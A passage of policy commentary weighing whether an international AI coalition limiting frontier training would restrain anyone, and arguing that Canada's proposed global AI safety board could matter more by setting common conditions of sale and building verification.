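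The main objection to an AI coalition is that a limit on frontier training would restrain almost nobody, because the members host almost no frontier developers. A landmine ban at least removed mines from the states that joined. A training limit could even stop a European or Canadian company from catching up, leaving the members more dependent on models whose development they cannot influence. The researcher Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks that using domestic regulation in such countries to constrain frontier development was always unlikely to work and has become counterproductive. He thinks they should concentrate on how people use AI. Ministers could also present a new institution as an answer to a danger it cannot address.

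The objection is decisive against a coalition that mainly promises to limit its own members' training, but much weaker against one that sets common conditions of sale and builds the means of verification, because those measures would bind foreign companies now and could serve a larger treaty later. Canada's proposed board looks more like the second kind of coalition. On 3 December Solomon called the board urgent but would not confirm that it would ever exist, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).
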